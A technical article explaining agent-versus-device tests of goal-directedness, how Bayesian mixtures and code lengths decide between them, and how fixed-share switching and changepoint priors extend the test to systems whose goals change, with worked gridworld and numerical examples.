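# Switching and changepoint priors in agent-versus-device tests of changing behaviour

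## Agents, devices and code lengths

An agent-versus-device test compares two ways of describing a system's behaviour. An agent hypothesis describes the behaviour as nearly optimal action for some goal in a given environment, while a device hypothesis describes it as a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to the next output. The better description gives the observed actions a higher probability, which is equivalent to encoding them in fewer bits. Switching priors and changepoint priors extend the test to systems whose behaviour changes partway through the observation, for instance because the goal changes. They allow the hypothesis to change from one step to the next, and each change adds bits to the code length.

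Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed the test and tried it out on paths through a small maze.

### Dennett's stances

The distinction behind the test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three stances an opponent could take to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's physical state forward, which would work in principle but take enormous labour. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions and trust the machine to run as designed. From the intentional stance, the opponent would ascribe goals and information to the machine, work out the most rational move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex to predict from any stance but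 the intentional one. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter, so the same person may take one stance as an opponent and another as a repairman.

By this standard, everything seems to count as an agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raised the problem with a lectern, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay where it is, and the prediction that it will stay always comes true. Dennett answered that the description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and tailored the desire to fit. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (decision problems in which the agent observes only part of the situation), summarise Dennett's criterion as interpreting a system as an agent if the intentional stance improves predictions beyond those of the physical stance.

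Orseau and colleagues made that comparison computable. They left out the design stance and replaced the physical and intentional stances with classes of probabilistic hypotheses. In their work, a device is any rule that turns the history of inputs and outputs into probabilities for the next output, not a simulation of atoms. "Turn when there is a wall ahead" is therefore a device, though it is arguably closer to Dennett's design stance than to physics.

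Their first informal example is a falling stone. The goal "to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the fall, while Newtonian physics gives the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, can choose strong moves without search and is in that sense purely reactive. But describing it as a device would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, while describing it as an agent requires only the goal of winning at go.

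### The two mixtures

At each step the system receives an input and returns an action. A single device hypothesis d gives a probability to each action in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence. Since nobody knows beforehand which device to try, the test takes a weighted average over all of them, called a mixture:

P(actions | device) = Σ w(d) · P(actions | d)

The weights w(d) are prior probabilities and add up to 1. Devices that predict badly soon contribute almost nothing to the mixture, so it needs no separate step for picking the best device. In the idealised version, with no limit on computation, the weight of a device is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that describes it. A variant also accounts for running time.

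An agent hypothesis needs more machinery. It combines a goal, in the form of a function that rewards some situations and not others, with a model of the environment. Planning then yields the best actions at every step, meaning those with the highest expected reward when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If the hypothesis allowed only best actions, a single slip would reduce its probability to zero. Orseau and colleagues therefore use ε-greedy policies. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions, each equally likely. With probability ε it takes one of the remaining actions, again each equally likely. (The usual definition in reinforcement learning spreads the ε share over all actions, the best ones included.)

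Nobody has to choose ε. Averaging over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives a closed formula. Suppose there are four possible actions, exactly one of them is best at every step, and the system took the best action k times in T steps. The probability of the sequence for that goal is then

1/(T + 1) · 1/C(T, k) · (1/3)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k steps out of T. Twenty faultless steps have probability 1/21. A fair four-sided die would produce the same twenty actions about once in a trillion tries. Where two actions are equally good and the system takes one of them, the step contributes a further factor of 1/2. The agent mixture averages these probabilities over the goals, with equal weights if the list of goals is finite.

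A single ε makes errors equally likely everywhere, which is a rough model of how systems fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent on grid tasks chose optimal actions less often the farther it was from the goal, with a linear decline for distances below 20 steps. An ε-greedy description can still fit such an agent, but it needs more bits to encode the errors than a description that accounts for distance.

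### Probability as code length

Long sequences have tiny probabilities, which are easier to handle as logarithms. The code length of a sequence under a hypothesis is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat if it is base e. One nat is 1.443 bits.

A code length is literally the length of a codeword. If a sender and a receiver agree on a hypothesis before the observation starts, the sender can give short codewords to the sequences that the hypothesis makes likely and long codewords to the others. A sequence of probability p then takes log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, in any code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Predicting a sequence well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well.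 Before rounding, an action with probability 1/4 adds 2 bits to the code length, and an action with probability 0.9 adds 0.15 bits.

Because probabilities multiply, code lengths add, so each step of a run adds its own code length to the total. A mixture that gives weight w to a hypothesis gives the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, so its code length is at most log(1/w) longer than under that hypothesis alone. With four equally weighted goals, not knowing the goal adds at most 2 bits to the code length of the whole run, however long it lasts.

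The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns because they allow a shorter description of behaviour than a record of all the underlying processes. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* traces this idea from minimum description length to Bayesian inference. Minimum description length is the principle of preferring the hypothesis with the shortest total code.

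### From margin to verdict

Orseau and colleagues give the agent mixture and the device mixture a prior probability of one half each. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here, and its logarithm is the margin m, the device code length minus the agent code length. With m in nats, the verdict is

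P(agent | actions) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A positive margin favours the agent hypothesis. An observer who starts from other prior odds adds the logarithm of those odds to m.

The verdict depends on what went into the two mixtures, so Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every deterministic rule of behaviour is the only optimal rule for some combination of goal and environment, such as an environment where any departure from the rule ends all chance of success. Being optimal for some goal therefore cannot separate agents from devices. The companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*,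 adds that the 2018 test assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

The theorem establishes that a suitable goal exists, but not how many bits it takes to state. A goal that spells out the rule action by action needs roughly as many bits as the rule, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it no advantage over the device, much like the lectern's desire to stay put. McGregor and colleagues note that their framework cannot rank attributions, and they suspect that such tailor-made ones will rarely help to explain a real agent. The 2018 test ranks them through its prior weights. The prior in its experiments is very restrictive, with four hand-picked goals.

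### The gridworld

The maze is a grid of cells with walls. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in fixed places. The experimenters choose the triangle's path, so the runs show how the test judges a given path but provide no evidence about any learning system. Each balloon is one goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. Solving the maze once for each balloon gives the best moves towards it from every cell.

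A device has much less to go on. Its input is the kind of cell directly ahead in the direction of the last action: wall, empty, or one of the four balloons. Combined with the last action, this makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one action to each context, which allows 4^24 different rules, more than 10^14. To allow for noise, the device mixture gives every context its own probabilities for the four actions and averages over all possible values. If a context came up n times and the four actions followed it n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, it contributes the factor

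3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

At each step, an action has probability (n + 1)/(N + 4), where n is the number of times it has already followed the current context and N is the number of earlier visits to that context. An action that always follows the same context has probability 1/4 on the first visit, then 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. Encoding these four actions takes 3.56 nats, against 5.55 nats for a die. The code length per action falls quickly for regular reactions, whether or not they serve a goal.

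### Runs with no change of goal

Orseau and colleagues report the code lengths below in nats. The margins are differences between these code lengths, and the probabilities come from the formula for the verdict.

| Run | Device | Agent | Margin | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 | about 0.0000000035 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 0.999 |
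| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 | 0.08 |

Running in circles is the clearest device. A loop of four moves, repeated six times, meets the same four contexts six times each and always continues in the same way. The device formula charges 17.7 nats for that, close to the reported 18.01. No balloon explains the loop, because every approach turns into a retreat, and the agent mixture needs more nats than the 34.7 that a die would need for 25 moves. (The paper prints 19.40 for the size of the margin where its own code lengths differ by 19.47, which changes nothing in the verdict.)

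The direct run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or 6.85 × 1.443 = 9.88 bits. For an observer who began with no preference, the odds for the agent are therefore 2^9.88, or about 944 to 1, a probability of 0.999. An observer who began at 1,000 to 1 against agents would subtract ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats and end with a probability just below one half. The device description is also reasonable here, since a path through corridors contains many repeated moves.

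On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, yet the agent hypothesis still won, and by a larger margin than on the direct run. Orseau and colleagues attribute this result to how hard the blue balloon is to reach. If no move ran into a wall, every step changed the distance to the balloon by one, so 51 steps led closer and 15 led away. Without the errors that ε allows, the agent hypothesis would have given this path probability zero.

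For random moves, the verdict of 0.92 for the device means only that the device mixture did less badly than the agent mixture. Both did worse than chance, since a die needs just 138.6 nats to encode 100 moves. The test assumes that one of its two mixtures explains the run, so the reader has to compare their code lengths with the die's to see that both descriptions failed.

Orseau and colleagues also report a wall-following run and classify it as a device. The two published code lengths differ by 25.46 nats, but the paper gives the margin as 17.24, so the size of the margin is unreliable.

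A single description fits each of these paths from beginning to end. Now take a 40-step path that makes 20 faultless moves towards one balloon and then 20 towards another, and suppose that each step has one best action for each balloon and that the two never coincide. Half of the moves are then errors for either goal alone, and the formula for ε-greedy policies gives 51.3 nats, barely less than the 55.5 nats for a die. Forty faultless moves towards one balloon would take 3.7 nats, and each half of the path, coded separately with its own goal, takes 3.0. Almost all of the 51.3 nats therefore comes from using one goal for both halves. The device mixture avoids this difficulty because the same reaction works in a straight corridor whichever balloon is at the end, so a system that pursues two goals in turn can be classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues included one run of this kind, first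 towards the magenta balloon and then towards the green one, and for that run they let the goal change along the way.

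## Fixed share: a prior over sequences of goals

If the goal can change, an agent hypothesis must specify a goal for each step instead of one goal for the whole run. With N goals and T steps, there are N^T possible sequences of goals. The switching agent is a mixture over all of them, with a prior that gives less weight to sequences with more changes, as long as a change is improbable at any one step. For the maze's four balloons and a path of 40 steps, there are 4^40 sequences, or about 10^24, which is too many to sum one at a time. The fixed share procedure computes the same total with roughly N operations per step.

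Fixed share comes from research on online prediction, where a forecaster combines the predictions of several methods, called experts, and finds out after every step how well each one did. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) wanted a forecaster that would do almost as well as someone who divided the data into segments in hindsight and picked the best expert for each. In an agent-versus-device test, the goals take the place of the experts, since each goal assigns a probability to the next action.

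### Bayes, then share

The procedure keeps one weight for each goal. Let w_t(g) be the weight of goal g just before step t, starting from 1/N for every goal, and let P(x_t | g) be the probability that goal g gives to the action x_t, in view of everything that happened earlier in the run. For ε-greedy goals, ε is a fixed number here, chosen before the run. The mixture gives the action the probability

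P(x_t | past) = Σ_g w_t(g) · P(x_t | g)

Two updates follow. The first is Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of goals that predicted the action well:

v_t(g) = w_t(g) · P(x_t | g) / P(x_t | past)

The second is the sharing step, in which every goal gives up a fraction α of its weight and the other N − 1 goals receive equal parts of it:

w_{t+1}(g) = (1 − α) · v_t(g) + α · (1 − v_t(g)) / (N − 1)

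α is the switching rate. 1 − v_t(g) is the combined weight of all the other goals, so a single subtraction replaces a sum over them. If every pair of goals had its own switching probability, the sharing step would take about N² operations. The code length of the whole run is the sum of log₂(1/P(x_t | past)) over the steps.

*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), a paper on data compression, gives a version that skips the division in Bayes' rule. The weights then shrink as the run goes on, and their sum after the last step is the probability of the whole run. The algorithm stores N numbers, however long the run.

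With α = 0, the sharing step changes nothing, which leaves the static agent, the mixture over goals that never change. Its weakness is that the weights can drift very far apart. With ε fixed at 0.05, a best move has probability 0.95 and any other particular move has probability 0.0167. On the earlier 40-step path, which changes balloons halfway, each of the first 20 moves therefore multiplies the odds against the second balloon by 57. By the time the path changes direction, the odds are about 10^35 to 1, and the static agent needs all 20 remaining moves to bring them back to even. With α = 0.025, sharing keeps every goal's weight at 0.0083 or more, so two moves in the new direction are enough to put the second balloon ahead.

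### The hidden Markov model

Herbster and Warmuth did not need the two updates to be more than a rule of thumb. They allowed for many ways of scoring a prediction, and their first update, the loss update, multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's loss at that step and η is a constant. If the loss is the code length in nats and η is 1, this factor is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) point out in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that the loss update then becomes Bayes' rule.

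*Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences* (Monteleoni, 2003) starts instead with a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, the next state depends only on the present one, and each state determines the probabilities of what an observer sees. In Monteleoni's model, the hidden state is the identity of the expert that currently predicts best. Ordinary Bayesian updating in this model yields fixed share.

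For a switching agent, the hidden state is the current goal. The first goal is equally likely to be any of the N. At each later step, the goal stays the same with probability 1 − α and changes to each other goal with probability α/(N − 1). Monteleoni drops the textbook hidden Markov model's requirement that each action depend only on the current goal. That requirement fails in a maze, where the best move also depends on the triangle's position and so on its earlier moves. The observer has a record of those moves, so P(x_t | g) is known at every step.

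To see that nothing gets lost, let F_t(g) be the sum, over all sequences of t goals that end in g, of the prior weight of the sequence times the probability it gives to the first t actions. Every sequence with goal g at step t + 1 had some goal h at step t. Therefore

F_{t+1}(g) = P(x_{t+1} | g) · Σ_h F_t(h) · a(h → g)

where a(h → g) is 1 − α if h and g are the same goal and α/(N − 1) if they differ. Two sequences that have the same goal at step t face the same future, whatever came before, so their contributions can be merged into one number. This recursion is the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models. The sum over h is the sharing step, the multiplication by P(x_{t+1} | g) is the Bayes update, and dividing F_t(g) by the total over all goals gives v_t(g). The total after step T is exactly the mixture over all N^T sequences.

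The merging works only if a goal's predictions do not depend on how long it has been the current goal. A hypothesis that restarts learning at every change breaks this condition and needs a changepoint mixture instead.

### Sharing to the other goals or to all goals

The literature uses the name fixed share for two slightly different rules. In the version above, a goal's shared weight goes only to the other goals, so every switch is a real change. In the alternative, all the shared weight goes into a common pool and every goal gets an equal part, including the goal that gave it up:

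w_{t+1}(g) = (1 − α) · v_t(g) + α/N

If the switching probability α is shared equally among all N goals, including the current one, the model can "switch" from a goal to itself. The probability of a real change is then α(N − 1)/N. With two goals, a rate of 0.1 shared between both gives the same prior as a rate of 0.05 assigned only to the other goal.

According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013), Herbster and Warmuth ruled out switches from an expert to itself. Koolen and de Rooij allow them because the formulas are simpler. Bousquet and Warmuth also allow them in their basic scheme, but Veness and colleagues share an expert's weight only with the other experts.

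At the same α, encoding a change to a particular goal takes log₂((N − 1)/α) bits if the shared weight goes only to the other goals, and log₂(N/α) bits if it goes to all goals. The difference is one bit per change for two goals and 0.0014 bits for a thousand. With few goals, a published switching rate is ambiguous unless the reader knows which rule it belongs to. At α = 1 the two rules are no longer similar, which matters for goals that switch very often. From here on, α is the share that goes to the other goals.

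### What a sequence of goals costs

Suppose that a sequence of goals contains m switches. Its first goal has probability 1/N. Of the T − 1 later steps, m bring a change to a particular other goal and T − 1 − m bring none. The prior weight of the sequence is the product

1/N · (α/(N − 1))^m · (1 − α)^(T − 1 − m)

which is the formula that Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, gives for the same model. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns it into a number of bits:

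log₂ N + m · log₂((N − 1)/α) + (T − 1 − m) · log₂(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the first goal, and the second is the number needed to specify the changes, including the choice of each new goal. The last term adds log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits each time the goal could have changed but did not, so a system that never changes its goal has a longer code length under this prior than under the static agent's.

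Every step after the first costs something either way, so what counts is the difference. Compared with no change at the same step, a change adds

log₂((N − 1)(1 − α)/α)

bits, and this is the switch cost. For the 40-step path with four balloons and α = 0.025, it is 6.87 bits. The whole sequence of goals costs 2 bits for the first balloon, 6.91 for the change and 1.39 for the 38 steps without one, 10.29 bits in total. With ε at 0.05 the 40 faultless moves add 2.96 bits. The sum is 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats, against 51.3 nats for a single goal with ε left free to fit the errors.

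The number of bits a switch adds also determines whether an odd action looks like a slip or a change of mind. Suppose there are two goals, α is 0.1, and each action has probability 0.8 under the goal it fits and 0.1 under the other. An action that doesn't fit the current goal then takes 3 more bits to encode than one that does. A change of goal adds log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and an excursion to the other goal and back adds 6.34. In the middle of a run, one or two odd actions therefore take fewer bits to describe as slips (3 or 6), while three take fewer as an excursion. At the end of a run, no switch back is needed, so two odd actions already favour a change.

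For a given number of switches, one value of α makes the sequence cheapest. Only two terms of the cost contain α:

m · log₂(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) · log₂(1/(1 − α))

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives m/α = (T − 1 − m)/(1 − α), and hence α = m/(T − 1), the fraction of possible changes that took place. The cost rises on both sides of this value, so it is a minimum. Substituting it gives the entropy form of the cost:

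log₂ N + m · log₂(N − 1) + (T − 1) · H(m/(T − 1))

where H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The entropy term is close to the number of bits needed to specify where the switches fall. The 40-step path has 39 possible places for its one switch, and identifying one of them takes log₂ 39 = 5.29 bits. The entropy term is 6.71 bits. The extra 1.42 bits arise because the prior doesn't assume exactly one switch and also gives probability to paths with none, two or more. For a fixed number of switches m, the term grows only logarithmically with T, and it lies between m · log₂((T − 1)/m) and that value plus 1.44 bits per switch. Herbster and Warmuth's bound on the extra loss has the same two parts, one proportional to m log N for choosing the experts and one proportional to m log(T/m) for placing the switches.

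These results hold whatever the system does, even if it has no goals or does not change them at rate α. As with any mixture, the switching agent's code length is at most the code length of the actions under a given sequence of goals plus the code length of that sequence under the prior. Koolen and de Rooij accordingly treat the prior as part of a code, judged by how many extra bits it can add in the worst case, rather than as a belief about how the data came about. The minimising rate, m/(T − 1), is of little direct use because m is only known after the run. Decaying and learned rates are two ways around this.

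Bousquet and Warmuth compared fixed share with a static mixture in simulations, using squared error as the loss, 20,000 artificial experts and 1,400 trials. In each stretch of 200 trials, one expert predicted much better than the rest. The static mixture settled on the first good expert and did well only in the stretches where that expert was the best. Fixed share had slightly higher loss at the start of each stretch and then recovered. But in another run, where stretches of 200 trials for one expert alternated with stretches of 50 for a second, fixed share did worse than the static mixture. Fifty trials were too few for the second expert's weight to rise, probably because the formula gives a penalty of 9.9 nats for picking one expert out of 20,000, while 50 trials at the simulation's error rates provide only about 7.5 nats of evidence on average.

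The second expert had to start from nearly zero weight each time, because fixed share does not record which goals were useful before. Bousquet and Warmuth fix this by returning part of the shared weight to experts that did well earlier in the run. For an agent that alternates between two goals out of a long list, this would give each return a smaller penalty than a first visit.

### A worked example

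This example has two goals, A and B, and four steps. The four observed actions have probabilities 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 under A, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 under B. The switching rate, which is the probability of changing to the other goal between steps, is 0.1.

Each goal alone gives the run a probability of only 0.8² · 0.1² = 0.0064, or 7.29 bits, and so does the static mixture of the two. Fixed share processes the run as follows.

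| Step | Weight of A before | Weight of B before | Probability of the action | Bits | Weight of B after Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 1.15 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.668 | 0.58 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.877 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 2.43 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.466 | 1.10 | 0.897 |

The second row shows both updates. After the first action, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 0.889 and B a weight of 0.111. The fixed-share step then takes nine tenths of A's weight and adds a tenth of B's, so A's new weight is 0.800 + 0.011 = 0.811.

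Before rounding, the four code lengths add up to 5.27 bits. On the second step fixed share uses 0.11 bits more than the static mixture, because it has moved some weight to a goal that was predicting badly. That weight shortens the code over the last two steps, where fixed share uses 3.53 bits and the static mixture uses 5.67.

The best single sequence of goals is AABB. Encoding it under the prior takes 4.63 bits: 1 for the first goal, 3.32 for the switch and 0.30 for the two steps without one. Encoding the actions takes another 1.29 bits, for a total of 5.91 (sums may differ by 0.01 because of rounding). The mixture of all sixteen sequences therefore takes 0.65 bits less than AABB alone. The table shows where the difference comes from.

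| Sequence of goals | Prior weight | Probability of the actions | Product | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.0405 | 0.4096 | 0.01659 | 64% |
| AAAA | 0.3645 | 0.0064 | 0.00233 | 9% |
| BBBB | 0.3645 | 0.0064 | 0.00233 | 9% |
| AAAB | 0.0405 | 0.0512 | 0.00207 | 8% |
| ABBB | 0.0405 | 0.0512 | 0.00207 | 8% |
| The other eleven together | 0.1495 | | 0.00060 | 2% |

AABB contributes 64% of the mixture's total probability. The rest comes from other explanations of the same four actions, in which the goal never changed and two actions were slips, or the goal changed a step earlier or later and one action was a slip.

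The 5.91 bits are the length of a two-part message that first names the sequence AABB and then gives the actions. The receiver needs only the actions, but a two-part code has a separate codeword for the same actions under each of the sixteen sequences and never uses fifteen of them. The mixture combines all sixteen into one shorter codeword.

The saving grows when it is hard to tell exactly when the goal changed. In a maze, the routes to two balloons may share a corridor, so that seven moves in a row have the same probabilities under both goals. The change could then have happened at any of eight points, all with the same prior weight and the same fit to the actions. A two-part message has to specify one of these points, while the mixture adds up the probabilities of all eight and so saves at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

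The mixture "beats its best member" only if we count the bits for that member's prior probability. Someone who knew beforehand that the goals would be AABB would need 1.29 bits, and no mixture can do better, since a weighted average of probabilities never exceeds the largest one. Koolen and de Rooij (2008) write in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* that mixing over sequences of experts often predicts significantly better than any single sequence. This can hold only for a sequence that the forecaster fixes in advance, not for the one that turns out best in hindsight. Their comparison with static mixtures needs no such qualification, because a mixture over sequences can beat the best single expert and a static mixture never can. In the example, the mixture over sequences needs 2.02 bits less than either goal alone.

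The running weights are a limited record of when the goal changed. In the example, B has a weight of 0.528 after the third action, so the observer can hardly tell whether the goal has changed or the action was a slip. The fourth action also fits B, which raises the probability that B was already the goal at step 3 to 0.83. The forward recursion never revises its earlier weights, but the backward algorithm does so with a second pass through the data, starting from the end. The related Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of goals. Deciding between agent and device requires neither algorithm, because the decision depends only on the total probability.

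### Compression and model selection

Herbster and Warmuth published a conference paper called *Tracking the Best Expert* in 1995, and the 1998 article has the same title. Koolen and de Rooij credit them with being the first to consider a best expert that changes over time. Bousquet and Warmuth trace the first bounds of this type to 1994 work by Littlestone and Warmuth.

Researchers in data compression wanted the same thing because one program may compress one part of a file better, while a second program does better on another part. Paul Volf and Frans Willems published their switching method in 1998 to combine two such programs. Koolen and de Rooij describe it as very close to fixed share, except that it averages over the switching rate instead of fixing it. To do so, it must track how many switches each sequence has made so far, and its running time grows with the square of the length of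 the data.

In Bayesian model selection, the best model depends on how much data there is. A simple model often predicts better at first because it has few parameters to estimate, but a richer model overtakes it once its estimates have settled. A static mixture can't take advantage of this change, because it predicts only about as well as the single model that is best over the whole sequence. The switch distribution, which Tim van Erven and colleagues proposed in 2007, puts a prior on sequences of models, so the mixture can start with the simple model and move to the richer one. Each switch has a fixed probability of being the last, which suits settings where one model eventually predicts best and stays best.

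Veness and colleagues took their setup mostly from the switch distribution, but replaced the chance of a last switch with a switching rate for each step. They noted how much the approaches overlap. They added switching to a compression method called context tree weighting, which had previously used only static mixtures. The switching version gave consistently better compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files.

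## Setting the switching rate

The switching rate α is an assumption about how often the system changes its goal. A constant α of 0.05, for instance, means about five expected changes in 100 steps. If the system changes its goal much more or much less often than α implies, the switching agent's code length grows and the margin falls by the same number of bits. An observer can fix α before the run, let it decay during the run, or average over many values.

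### A constant rate

Monteleoni, working with Tommi Jaakkola, proved a limit on how much a wrong constant rate can cost. Let L(α) be the code length of the run under fixed share with rate α, and let α* be the rate that would have made it shortest, which nobody knows until the run is over. Then

L(α) − L(α*) ≤ (T − 1) · D(α*‖α)

D is the relative entropy between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability α* and one that lands heads with probability α:

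D(α*‖α) = α* · log₂(α*/α) + (1 − α*) · log₂((1 − α*)/(1 − α))

This is the average number of extra bits per toss needed to encode tosses of the first coin with a code designed for the second. It is zero if the two rates are equal.

The proof compares the prior weight of each sequence of goals under the two rates. The logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is a linear function of the number of changes in the sequence. When sequences are weighted by their posterior probability under α*, the average number of changes is α*(T − 1), since otherwise a slightly different rate would have given a shorter code. The average logarithm is therefore (T − 1) · D(α*‖α), and because the logarithm is concave, the loss can't exceed this average.

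For a run of 100 steps whose best rate is 0.05, the bound gives these values.

| Rate used | Largest possible loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 21.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 70.6 |

A rate five times too low adds at most 5.9 bits, but a rate five times too high can add 20.6. The high rate adds bits at every step without a change, which is most steps, while the low rate adds bits only at the few changes. An observer who is unsure of α should therefore guess low, but not zero, because a rate of zero rules out changes and makes the bound infinite.

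The loss reaches the bound when the actions leave no doubt about the sequence of goals, for example if there are two goals and each predicts with certainty an action that the other excludes. Then a wrong rate adds a fixed number of bits per step to the code length, however long the run. Usually the actions leave some doubt, and α* need not equal the fraction of steps at which the goal changed. In the earlier four-step example, the goal changes at one of three possible places in the most plausible sequence, a fraction of 1/3, but the best rate is 0.36. That rate gives a code length of 4.48 bits, compared with 5.27 for the rate of 0.1 used there. The loss is 0.78 bits, below the bound of 1.06.

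A badly chosen rate can be worse than no switching at all. Monteleoni tested fixed share on a problem from wireless networking, where a device saves energy by sleeping but must wake to check for incoming data. The experts were ten sleeping times between 100 milliseconds and one second. On a four-hour record of network traffic, the best switching rate was extremely low, and the static mixture did better than fixed share for most values of α.

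An observer might estimate α from other runs of the same system, or fit it to people's judgments of when a goal changed. Choosing the α that best fits the run under test is legitimate only if the code length includes the bits needed to specify α. Otherwise the probabilities of all possible runs add up to more than 1, and the agent hypothesis gets an unfair advantage over the device hypothesis.

### A decaying rate

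At a constant switching rate of 0.05, the steps without a change add about 7.3 bits over 100 steps and 74 over 1,000. This total grows much more slowly if the rate falls over time.

Veness and colleagues set the rate for a change between steps t − 1 and t to 1/t. They proved that naming a sequence of goals with m changes over n steps then takes at most

(m + 1) · (log₂ N + log₂ n)

bits. A change at step t takes log₂ t bits, plus log₂(N − 1) for the choice of the new goal, and log₂ t is never more than log₂ n. The steps without a change have probabilities (t − 1)/t, and if the goal never changes, these multiply to

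1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · (n − 1)/n = 1/n

The steps without a change therefore take log₂ n bits in total, or slightly less if there are changes. Adding log₂ N for the first goal gives the full bound. With four goals and 100 steps, the bound is 8.6 bits for no changes, 17.3 for one and 51.9 for five.

The bound grows like m log(NT), as does the usual guarantee for fixed share. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a guarantee of this order for all mixable losses, a class that includes code length. For losses that are only bounded, its guarantee is weaker and grows with the square root of T.

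Orseau and colleagues adopted this schedule for their run with a change of goal. They write the rate as 1/(t + 1) for a change after step t, which is the same schedule counted from the step before the change. Their text describes it as the probability of moving to a different goal, but their update formula shares the weight among all N goals, including the current one, and a footnote calls this a simplification. Under the formula, a change to a particular other goal has probability

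1/(N(t + 1))

and the current goal stays with probability

t/(t + 1) + 1/(N(t + 1)) = (tN + 1)/(N(t + 1))

The second probability is tN + 1 times the first, so a change after step t takes log₂(tN + 1) more bits than staying. With four goals, the difference is 2.3 bits after the first step, 5.4 after step 10 and 8.6 after step 100.

*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) gives a more general form, in which both the switching rate and the division of the shared weight can vary over time. Encoding a switch to goal g then takes log₂(1/ρ) + log₂(1/q(g)) bits, where ρ is the current rate and q(g) is the fraction of the shared weight given to g. If the weight is divided equally among N goals, the second term is log₂ N. A procedure that learns which goal is likely to come next can reduce this term.

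Under the schedule 1/(t + 1), the expected number of sharing events in T steps is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or roughly ln T. For 100 steps the sum is 4.2, and with four goals, three quarters of the events change the goal. Almost half of the expected events fall within the first ten steps. The expected number of changes between steps 10 and 100 is about the same as between steps 100 and 1,000.

This pattern suits a system that tries several goals early and then settles. Koolen and de Rooij note that decaying rates work well if the changes cluster towards the beginning, but that this may be unrealistic and may add unnecessary bits. Agent-versus-device tests raise another problem, because t counts from the start of the observation, which may be unrelated to the system's age. Suppose a robot changes its goal 100 steps after the observer starts watching. Encoding the change takes 8.6 bits. If the observer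 had arrived 90 steps later, it would take 5.4 bits, and this difference alone would make the odds for the agent hypothesis almost ten times as high. Unless there is reason to think the system was new when the observation began, the decaying rate is hard to justify as a claim about its goals. It is easier to defend as a code with a good worst-case guarantee.

The count used to set the switching rate also mattered in data compression. The method of Veness and colleagues applies switching separately in many contexts, each covering only part of the data. They first made the rate in each context fall as the number of visits to that context grew, but this compressed poorly. A rate that fell with the total length of the data worked much better. This rate was also lower, because the total length is at least as large as the number of visits to any context.

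The rate can also fall faster than 1/t. With the 1/t schedule, the prior gives zero probability to a goal that changes a few times and then stays fixed for ever. Koolen and de Rooij describe a rate that falls fast enough to keep the expected number of changes finite even in an infinite run. The number of bits the prior adds then depends on the time of the last change rather than the length of the run, so it no longer grows without limit after a system has settled. Late changes add slightly more bits than they do with 1/t.

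They also describe a prior on segment lengths, which makes the probability of a change depend on how long the current goal has lasted. A constant α is the special case in which this probability is the same however long the goal has lasted. The prior can take advantage of clustered changes, but the running time of inference with it generally grows with the square of T.

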